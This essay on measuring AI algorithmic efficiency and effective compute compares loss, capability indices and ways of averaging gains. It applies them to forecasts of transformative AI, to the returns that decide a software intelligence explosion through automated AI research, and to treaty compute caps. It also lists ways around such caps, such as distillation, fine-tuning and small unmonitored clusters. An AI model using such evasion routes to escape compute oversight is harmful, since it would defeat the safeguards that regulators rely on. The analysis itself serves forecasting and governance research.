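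This explanation fits the earlier period well, when scores improved and loss did not. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, so gains from using tokens well would have to have slowed by coincidence at about the same time, and by about the right amount to keep the indices on their old trend. Other explanations are possible. The indices follow the best models from all developers, so they could miss a jump at OpenAI while another company was ahead. Item response curves are also nearly flat at the top, so once models solve almost every question in a test, even a large improvement adds little to their scores.

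The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in ECI was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals. Anthropic's own ECI trend roughly doubled in slope only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the single acceleration at each company had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, a trend line through the best models reflects which company is ahead as well as how fast methods are improving.

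### Tests on which progress did not speed up

The acceleration in capabilities was stronger on some kinds of test than on others. Epoch AI examined ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight possible trends, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, by fitting each one to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following months.

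On the first three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the precise rate is uncertain.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. The index uses the same S-shaped formula as the mathematics index, after correcting for guessing and for problems that nobody can solve perfectly. If guessing would give 25% and the best achievable result is 95%, a raw score of 60% counts as 50%, because it is halfway between the two. The scoring method therefore probably doesn't explain the difference.

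Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's test conditions might explain why the analysis found no acceleration on that benchmark. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like this. But the analysis could also have missed a real acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

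Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, so both suit reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately tried to improve at them. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A capability index therefore depends on which benchmarks people choose to write and include. If more of the tests in ECI resembled WeirdML, the index would probably show a smaller acceleration for the same models.

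Using loss avoids that choice but requires choosing the text on which to measure it, and the result can favour models whose training data resembled that text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmarks in the experiment with yearly recipes and datasets described earlier. Benchmark scores were noisier than losses, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

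### The effective compute each measure implies

To turn a fall in loss into effective compute, one can solve a scaling law for compute. If the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −p, then going from loss L₁ to loss L₂ multiplies effective compute by

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/p)

The result depends heavily on the irreducible loss E, the floor that Pachocki calls unknown. This example assumes that p is 0.1, close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 then means that effective compute rose about 17-fold if E is 0.3, about 95-fold if E is 0.5, and about 750-fold if E is 0.6. The exponent for OpenAI's models could also differ from 0.1. Even an exact record of loss therefore gives only a rough value for effective compute, unless the company also publishes its scaling law.

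When two models have equal losses, the ratio of their effective compute is 1 whatever E and p are. By this measure, o3 had about the same effective compute as GPT-4o.

An index gives a very different estimate. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on ECI. If their physical compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models, and compute alone produced the gain, then ten times the compute adds about 9.8 points. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would then correspond to about 180 times the compute. Better methods must have produced some of the yearly gain, so ten times the compute adds fewer than 9.8 points and the ratio should be higher. The calculation is crude and sensitive to small revisions. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.06 instead of 149, which narrows the gap to 20 points and lowers the ratio to about 110.

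Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training more directly, at about tenfold. This is a one-time gain from a new kind of training, not a yearly rate. The estimate also isn't specific to these two models, which differ in other ways.

| Basis | What it compares | Effective compute of o3 relative to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss | Prediction of text before post-training | About 1 |
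| Ho and Berg's estimate | Models with and without reasoning training | About 10 |
| Index points, crude conversion | Scores of 127 and 149 | About 180 |

The numbers differ because matching o3 means something different in each row. Repeating GPT-4o's pretraining would be enough to match o3 at predicting text. Matching o3 on hard mathematics problems by pretraining alone would take a far larger run, if any size would work. Reinforcement learning therefore has an efficiency gain of about 1 on text prediction and a large gain on hard mathematics, so a single general model can have several values of effective compute.

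Capability indices and pretraining loss also give different yearly rates. Aaron Scher estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score on a capability index fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues used loss and found a rate of about 2.8-fold. Over two years, Scher's range compounds to between 256- and 3,600-fold, compared with about 8-fold for Ho and colleagues. Scher's figure is for matching a score that larger models have already reached, which distillation makes much easier, and it includes gains from post-training that loss doesn't measure. The periods differ too, since Ho and colleagues used models from before the reasoning era.

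Index scores also depend on the compute a model uses while answering, which effective compute excludes by definition. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news's report on Pachocki's post, but it can greatly raise benchmark scores. With a strict limit on output tokens, o3 would lose much of its lead over GPT-4o, and the effective compute calculated from its score would fall even though its training was the same. Anyone reporting an index-based estimate therefore needs to state how many tokens the models could use, as well as the reference algorithm and the scale.

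## Forecasts and compute limits that rely on one rate

Forecasts and policies often compound a single yearly rate of efficiency improvement, so a modest error in the rate becomes a large error in the projected gain. Over five years, an improvement of 2-fold a year compounds to 32-fold, 3-fold a year to 243-fold, and 10-fold a year to 100,000-fold. Published estimates span a range wider than 2-fold to 10-fold a year. People have used such rates to predict when AI will transform the economy, to judge whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and to propose limits on the size of training runs.

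### A vision rate in a forecast of transformative AI

In 2023 Epoch AI published a model for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. In each simulated future, the model looks for the first year in which

A × I × F > T

Here A is the efficiency gain over earlier methods, I is the money spent on a training run, F is FLOP per dollar, and T is the effective compute that transformative AI would need. Epoch AI derived T from the Chinchilla scaling law for text. It estimated how well a model must predict text for a human judge to need a passage as long as a scientific paper, or much longer, to tell the model's writing from an expert's.

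For A, Epoch AI started from the rate it had measured in image classification, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Since progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in vision, it multiplied the rate by a "domain transfer" factor:

yearly growth of A, in orders of magnitude = 0.4 × domain transfer factor

The factor came from a poll of Epoch AI's own researchers, not from an experiment. They settled on a distribution with a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval from 0.36 to 1.24. The median lowers vision's efficiency gain from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

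Epoch AI didn't publish results for other values of the factor, but a simplified version of the model shows roughly how much it matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. The table shows how long it would take to reach that level if physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models, or only 1.3-fold a year because spending has levelled off and only chips improve.

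| Domain transfer factor | Efficiency gain per year | Years, compute growing 4.1-fold | Years, compute growing 1.3-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 23 |
| 0.66 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 1.24 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 10 |

The factor changes the date by two or three years while spending grows quickly, and by more than a decade once spending levels off. In Epoch AI's full model, spending slows as it approaches a limit set by the size of the world economy. The median forecast was 2029, but one simulation in ten gave a date of 2084 or later. The factor probably had little effect on the median but a large effect on the late dates.

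The publication is inconsistent about the vision rate. The main text gives 0.4, but the simulation described in the appendix draws values centred on 0.55. Those values match an earlier staff poll that the vision rate was supposed to replace. Using 0.55 instead of 0.4 has the same effect as raising the median transfer factor from 0.66 to 0.91.

T comes from a scaling law for text, so a rate measured on text would be a more natural choice than one measured on vision. Ho and colleagues later found a halving time of eight months, or about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, which corresponds to a transfer factor of 1.1. Anson Ho's 2026 guess of 10-fold a year corresponds to a factor of 2.5, and a factor that high had about a one in 300 chance under the poll's distribution. Ho's guess is rough and covers more than pretraining, but both figures suggest that the staff were too pessimistic about language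 models.

Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, also lowered its rate of software progress, partly because gains on benchmarks might not carry over to other work. Its original median was around 2050. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Lowering the rate to account for gains that don't carry over may be sensible in principle, but it can make a forecast worse if the measured rate was already too low.

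### Why the threshold for r is 1

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research improve the software, the better software gives more or better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Whether this happens depends largely on a number called r:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 0.5, that total has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

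Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first took three months, infinitely many doublings would finish in just over ten months, so in practice progress would continue until it neared some limit on how efficient software can be. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first four take 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for the accelerating and slowing cases, "foom" and "fizzle".

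### Building r from one domain

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it.

| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Post-training adds further improvements | 4 |
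| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Training runs stop growing | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns diminish as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves either outcome possible.

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the two ImageNet doubling times, 9 and 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap to researchers designing for ever larger hardware. But the two studies also used different methods, so hardware may explain only part of the gap. Without this factor, the final value would be 2.1. Forethought's comparison for language models, 8 months against 13 when compute stays fixed, would give 1.3 instead of 1.2. This agreement provides only limited support for the factor, because most of the 13-month rate comes from one change, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer.

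Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r separately for vision, reinforcement learning and language, using the number of published papers as the research input. All three central estimates are above 1 and language has the highest, but the estimates are so uncertain that their ranges overlap a lot. The inputs are also hard to assign to one domain. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which let signals skip over layers and drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that vision research.

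Ho and Whitfill's other estimate uses OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. They give compute a weight of about two thirds in producing research, so research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 a year (3-fold) by that figure gives an r of 0.96.

That figure applies to a company whose compute for experiments is growing. If that compute stops growing and AI labour supplies only the remaining third of research input, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by one third. The table shows the same calculation for a slower and a faster rate of efficiency improvement.

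| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | r | r with fixed compute for experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, language at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3-fold | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | Ho's later guess | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The choice of rate moves r across the threshold in the third column but not in the last. In this model, an explosion depends more on whether extra labour can replace experiments than on which efficiency estimate is right. The weight of two thirds is a guess based on how AI companies divide their spending. Ho and Whitfill recommend testing it by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

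### Davidson's correction for fixed compute

Scale-dependent improvements could make estimates of r too high, even if companies had unlimited compute for experiments. Companies have been making their training runs larger, which increases the gains from these improvements, and a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would lack that boost. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) accepts this objection but uses an invented example to argue that the bias is small.

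A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. To match the 2026 model with the methods of 2025, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP. The new methods therefore have an efficiency gain of about 3:

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

The company could remove the effect of the larger run by training a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at the old scale would be a factor of 2.5. Progress would then be about 24% slower than the company had measured on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for r.

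Measuring more often reduces the bias further. In the example, tripling compute makes a year's new ideas worth a third more. If the company measured every quarter, compute would grow only 1.3-fold between measurements, and each measurement would include only a quarter of the year's new ideas. If the ideas all depend on scale to the same degree, the four measurements together would overstate the year's gain by about 7%. The bias is large only when the reference algorithm is very old, such as the LSTM.

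With these numbers, Davidson's new argument favours an explosion more than the correction in the earlier table does. Replacing 9/16 with 0.76 would raise the final r from 1.2 to 1.6. But the numbers are made up, and Davidson is only guessing that companies measure progress this way. Davidson asks companies to publish the results of retraining with new methods at the old scale. Most public estimates cover many years and can't be used to measure the size of the bias.

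### Finding ideas without larger runs

Davidson takes the methods of 2026 as given and calculates what they would be worth at the compute of 2025, so the result doesn't show whether researchers would have found them without the larger runs. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable ideas often look useless in small experiments. Josephson's team tested several ideas on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale improved efficiency by a combined factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training at that size. Josephson estimates that ideas that depend on large compute, mainly the Transformer and its descendants, account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

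Josephson reports Davidson's reply that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can do fewer runs at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. This only partly supports the idea of a bottleneck. If hardware were fixed, researchers would lose access to new scales, but they would still have those chips and could keep running the mid-sized experiments that Josephson thinks are enough to identify promising ideas.

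Ho expects fixed training compute to slow progress more. According to Epoch AI's essay, existing models attribute to researchers progress that came from scaling up a few old ideas. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before and gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Redwood Research's median guess is about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates research at a company that goes as fast as it can. Ho adds that if much of the progress came from better data, automated researchers might get around the compute limit by continuing to improve the data without larger training runs.

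Forethought argues that scale dependence could count for or against an explosion. It lowers estimates of past progress at fixed compute, which suggests slower future progress. But it also makes the past a less reliable guide, because larger training runs may make new ideas useful. An explosion that started after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP could draw on ideas that don't help at 10²⁷. This is a reason to expect more from an explosion that follows a long hardware build-up, but it gives little support to one that starts with today's chips.

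### From better prediction to better research

All these calculations have to convert an efficiency gain on text or images into an amount of research. Davidson and Houlden do this in the step that multiplies r by 2. They count a doubling of software as anything that helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers. Doubling training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of about 1.4, which is half a doubling. It also lets a company train a better model, and Davidson and Houlden have to estimate how much more research that model would do. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With 1.7 instead of 2, the final r would be close to 1.

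Redwood Research tried a different conversion, from effective compute to standard deviations of human ability. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, a US university entrance test, and 1.4 higher on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for postgraduate study. For AlphaGo Zero, the estimate is 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Redwood Research settles on roughly 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase for professional work, with very large error bars, and warns that an AI could far exceed humans at some parts of a job and only match them at others.

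These exams test knowledge and reasoning, and loss on code measures how well a model predicts code. Research also requires choosing which experiments to run and judging ambiguous results. Even a precisely measured efficiency gain on text would therefore leave it unclear how much faster research would go.

Observing the research directly avoids some of this uncertainty. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. The published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

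Cotra treats overall capability as effective compute and works backwards from a doubling of its growth rate. If physical compute grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supply two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour productivity must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up.

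The two figures agree surprisingly well, but both are uncertain. The calculation assumes that each point on the index represents the same multiple of compute, and METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The result is still better evidence about research ability than a conversion from exam scores, because it starts from what researchers and their AI systems produced.

### How long a compute cap lasts

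Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Because they assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, they allow the limits to change and also propose restricting research on better algorithms.

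If a dangerous capability takes R FLOP today, a cap of K FLOP keeps it out of reach for

log(R / K) / log(m) years

where m is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. The table assumes a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a cap of 10²⁴. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) supplies the 10-fold and 400-fold rates, which are the median and maximum in a direct comparison of models with similar capability scores.

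| Fall in required compute per year | Source of the rate | How long the cap lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, language at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues' treaty | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 years |
| 60-fold | Top of Aaron Scher's range | 1.1 years |
| 400-fold | Maximum in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 months |

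The highest rates deserve little trust. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold difference monthly would imply a 240-million-fold improvement in a year.

A government could keep lowering the cap, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that the required compute eventually becomes small enough for unmonitored clusters. The proposed treaty allows up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If required compute falls 3-fold a year, three years from now they could reproduce the result of such a run in about two months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same rate with a run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have taken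 about 1,000 in 2024.

### Caps and improvements that depend on scale

A cap would probably also slow progress if much of the past 3-fold rate came from improvements that grow with compute. Forethought concludes that a cap would last longer than Scher and colleagues assume, and that this weakens the case for restricting research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, so a cap may slow the discovery of improvements as well as their use.

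Scale dependence has the opposite implication for a policy that lets training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Forethought mentions one such proposal, *AI 2040*, which would increase the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might still beat an LSTM 100-fold rather than 1,000-fold, so researchers would be very likely to notice it.

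Other improvements would do more under a cap. Strict filtering of training text helps small runs more than large ones. Developers could also train small models on the outputs of models trained before the ban. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could do most of what a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can do. *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, closes this loophole by counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists two more ways around a cap: fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and using more compute to produce each answer.

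Uneven gains make it hard to choose a single rate. Suppose the compute needed falls 10-fold a year for finding flaws in software and 2-fold a year for planning laboratory work. A cap set at one hundredth of the compute each skill needs today would last two years for the first skill and more than six and a half for the second. If the regulator used an average rate, the cap would still look safe after software attacks had become possible under it. A regulator who wants to prevent all of several dangers needs the fastest credible rate among the dangerous skills, and researchers have mostly measured efficiency gains in other tasks.

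### Effective compute as a legal or company threshold

Governments have generally set thresholds in physical FLOP, which an inspector can count without choosing a reference algorithm or a set of tasks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can change this figure to account for better algorithms and hardware, without converting it to effective compute.

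AI companies have used effective compute in their safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year called for tests after increases of more than twofold. The companies used these thresholds to decide when to test a model, not whether they could train or release it. An error in the multiplier would have made a test early or late, which is much less serious than allowing a dangerous training run. In 2024 Anthropic revised its trigger to count effective compute in the domains relevant to the risks, which partly accounts for the fact that one model can have different effective compute values for different skills.

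Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains the difference. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

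This rule doesn't need an efficiency gain, but like Zhu's price index it depends on the capability scale as well as the ranking. Suppose the best model's score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 160 in the next, so the rate of progress doubles. On another scale, the scores might be 130, 140 and 155. The rate would then have risen by only half, and the company would not have met the threshold.

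## How unequal gains can be combined

If a forecast or compute limit uses a single rate of efficiency gain, that rate has to be derived from measurements on different tasks. The table lists the main gains in training efficiency described so far.

| Task | What researchers held fixed | Gain | Period | Evidence on portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | AlexNet's accuracy | 44 | 2012–2019 | Mostly general techniques, but gains vary even within vision |
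| Translation | Seq2Seq's score | 61 | 2014–2017 | The Transformer spread to many fields, with very different gains |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero's playing strength | 8 | A year at most | The method also learned chess and shogi, but no one measured the gain there |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five's playing strength | 5 | A few months | Most of the saving was specific to the project |
| Predicting text, from published results | Pretraining loss | 22,000 | 2014–2023 | Measured on three text collections |
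| Predicting text, from experiments | Pretraining loss | 3,360 at 2023 budgets | 2012–2023 | Mostly the Transformer, whose lead grows more slowly in speech |
| Recipes and datasets for small language models | Average score on ten benchmarks | 15 | 2019–2025 | Gains from data depend heavily on the test |
| Optimisers (Distributed Shampoo) | A target score on each of eight workloads | About 1.4 | One comparison | From 1.0 to 2.3 on the workloads it finished |

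In every row, researchers fixed a level of performance and compared a newer method with an older one. People had already noticed progress on nearly all the tasks. But some targets were much harder to reach than others, and the runs ranged from tiny experiments to the largest of their day. The optimiser contest also measured time instead of operations.

Efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year in image classification, 3.9-fold in translation and 8-fold in Go. These figures are not equally reliable, and their average should not be read as an estimate of AI progress, but they can show what different kinds of average mean.

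### Three gains, several answers

Suppose a developer trains a separate system for each task, and last year spent 100 units of compute on each, or 300 in all. Suppose too that each gain is the same at every scale. With this year's methods, the developer could reach last year's results with 100/1.7 = 58.8 units for image classification, 25.6 for translation and 12.5 for Go. That is 97 units instead of 300, a saving of

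3 / (1/1.7 + 1/3.9 + 1/8) = 3.1

This is the harmonic mean of the three gains. It measures how much less compute the developer would need to repeat last year's work.

The developer may prefer to spend 100 units on each task again and get better systems. With last year's methods, the new systems would have cost 170, 390 and 800 units, or 1,360 in all. Dividing by the 300 units they now cost gives the arithmetic mean:

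(1.7 + 3.9 + 8) / 3 = 4.5

So this year's work would have required 4.5 times the budget without the new methods. This factor is higher than 3.1 because the mix of work has changed. The same budget now covers much more Go work than it did last year but only a little more image classification, so Go makes up most of the 1,360 units.

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product:

(1.7 × 3.9 × 8)^(1/3) = 3.8

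The geometric mean averages the growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so it describes how fast efficiency grew in a typical domain. Neither of the developer's two compute bills changes by a factor of 3.8.

A single model that does all three tasks has one training run, so its compute is not the sum of three separate budgets. Suppose last year's model used C units of compute, and the developer wants to use less without doing worse on any task. A new model trained with C/m units matches the old one on a task only if m is no larger than the gain on that task. It can therefore match the old model on all three only if m is at most 1.7, the smallest gain. At m = 1.7, the new model equals the old one at image classification and beats it at translation and Go.

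The reverse comparison gives 8. If the developer trains the new model with C units of compute, an old-method run needs 8C to match it on every task.

### The same problem in price statistics

Prices don't all change at the same rate either, so statisticians have argued for well over a century about how to average the changes. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes" (quoted in Diewert, 2021, *Consumer Price Index Theory*).

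Price statistics can be applied to efficiency gains by treating a domain's price as the physical compute needed for one unit of effective compute. If efficiency rises by a factor of Aᵢ, the price falls to 1/Aᵢ of what it was. The quantity bought is the effective compute, and spending is the physical compute.

A Laspeyres index prices last period's purchases at both sets of prices. Diewert shows that this is the same as averaging the price changes, weighted by each item's share of last period's spending. A Paasche index prices this period's purchases instead, and works out as a harmonic average weighted by this period's shares. Turned upside down, so that they measure gains instead of falling prices, the two become

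gain with base-period weights = 1 / Σ (sᵢ⁰ / Aᵢ)

gain with current-period weights = Σ (sᵢ¹ × Aᵢ)

where sᵢ⁰ and sᵢ¹ are domain i's shares of physical compute last year and this year. When all the shares are one third, these are the harmonic and arithmetic means above. The Laspeyres index puts the fall in the price of effective compute at 68% and the Paasche index at 78%. Diewert says the Laspeyres index is normally the higher of the two, because people tend to buy relatively more of whatever has become cheaper.

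A statistical agency usually has to publish one figure, and Diewert argues for the geometric mean of the two indexes, known as the Fisher index. For the three domains it gives √(3.09 × 4.53), or 3.75. The Törnqvist index instead takes a geometric mean of the individual price changes, weighted by each item's average share over the two periods. With equal shares, it is the unweighted geometric mean, 3.76. In the introduction to its volume on consumer price indexes, the IMF says that the main approaches lead to these two formulas and a similar third one. It says the three often give nearly the same result, except when the data have missing prices or large fluctuations.

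That agreement is a reason to use about 3.8 as a general summary of efficiency progress, but a developer who wants to know what repeating last year's work will cost may need a different figure.

The weights matter more than the name of the mean. John, in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, proves this for computer benchmarks, where the speedup on each program plays the part of the efficiency gain. The overall speedup is a harmonic mean weighted by running times on the old machine, and also an arithmetic mean weighted by running times on the new one. In the example, repeating last year's results takes 97 units, of which 61% go to image classification, 26% to translation and 13% to Go. The arithmetic mean with those weights is

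0.61 × 1.7 + 0.26 × 3.9 + 0.13 × 8 ≈ 3.1

which is the harmonic mean again. As John points out, programs can't take equal shares of the time on both machines unless every program speeds up equally. Someone who says that the domains "count equally" therefore has to add whether they take equal compute before the improvement or after it.

### The geometric mean and its critics

Computer designers have had the same dispute. In 1986 Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for benchmark results divided by those of a reference machine, because it gives consistent comparisons. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a textbook on computer design, illustrates this with two machines. Machine A runs one program in 1 second and another in 1,000 seconds, while machine B takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds. Relative to A, B's times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so A looks about five times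 as fast. Relative to B, A's times are 0.1 and 10, so B looks about five times as fast. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 whichever machine is the reference.

The arithmetic mean of efficiency gains can mislead when a new method is better on some tasks and worse on others, as optimisers and filtered datasets often are. If the new method needs a tenth of the compute on one task and ten times as much on another, its mean gain over the old method is 5.05, but the old method's mean gain over the new one is also 5.05. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing the other as the reference algorithm. The geometric mean prevents this because it is 1 in both directions.

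Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replies that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith's ultimate measure of a computer is the time it takes to do a given amount of work. Machine A needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs, one after the other, and machine B needs 110, so B is about nine times as fast, even though their geometric means are equal. According to *Choosing the Right Mean*, the machines would be equally fast only for someone who ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

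The geometric mean can reverse a ranking. Smith reworks an example from Fleming and Wallace's article, in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and another 40%. The weighted running times of the three processors are 28, 38 and 32, so the second is the slowest. Their weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, so the second appears to be the fastest. To avoid the reference problem, Smith proposes adding up the times before comparing the machines.

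Smith also calls the arithmetic mean of speeds useless, but John disagrees. John imagines a computer that runs circuit simulations for half the day and chemistry programs for the other half. Its overall speed is the arithmetic mean of its speeds on the two, because the time is split equally. Smith had assumed equal amounts of work instead. John's assumption fits a developer who uses the same amount of compute on each domain every year, while Smith's fits one who has to reproduce a fixed set of results.

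John suggests choosing a mean by whether the components add or multiply. Arithmetic and harmonic means suit components that add up to the whole, as running times do, while the geometric mean suits components that multiply, as the gains of successive amplifier stages do. By this test, the geometric mean is right for averaging one domain's gains over several years, because successive gains multiply, but wrong for averaging across separately trained systems, because the amounts of compute they use add up.

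A general model fits neither case. One training run serves every task, so there are no separate training costs to add, and being better at Go doesn't multiply a model's ability to translate. Smith's objection is therefore much weaker for a modern language model than for the separate systems of the 2010s. How to combine a general model's gains depends on how much its users value an improvement on one task compared with an improvement on another.

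### Compounding over several years

A forecaster usually wants a rate to apply year after year, and the averages behave very differently when used this way. The table assumes that each of the three domains keeps improving at its own yearly rate for five years. The gains are then 14-fold in image classification, 902-fold in translation and 32,768-fold in Go.

| Way of combining | One year | One-year figure compounded for five years | Five-year gains combined directly |
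| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest gain | 1.7 | 14 | 14 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.1 | 280 | 42 |
| Geometric mean | 3.8 | 750 | 750 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.5 | 1,900 | 11,000 |

Compounding the harmonic mean over five years predicts a 280-fold saving on the original results, but the actual saving is 42-fold. By then, image classification takes over 98% of the compute still needed to reproduce those results, so further progress in Go hardly reduces the total. Compounding the arithmetic mean underestimates the ratio of old-method to new-method compute for the new results, because Go comes to dominate the compute the old methods would need. Over the five years, the saving averages 2.1-fold a year and this ratio averages 6.5-fold, although the rate of progress in each domain stays constant.

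Price theory explains why the geometric mean avoids the problem. An index passes the circularity test if multiplying the change from year 0 to year 1 by the change from year 1 to year 2 always gives the change from year 0 to year 2. Diewert reports a proof that, given a few other reasonable conditions, the only index that passes is a geometric mean with constant weights. Constant weights ignore changes in what people buy, so Diewert considers this index unsuitable for official statistics when spending data are available.

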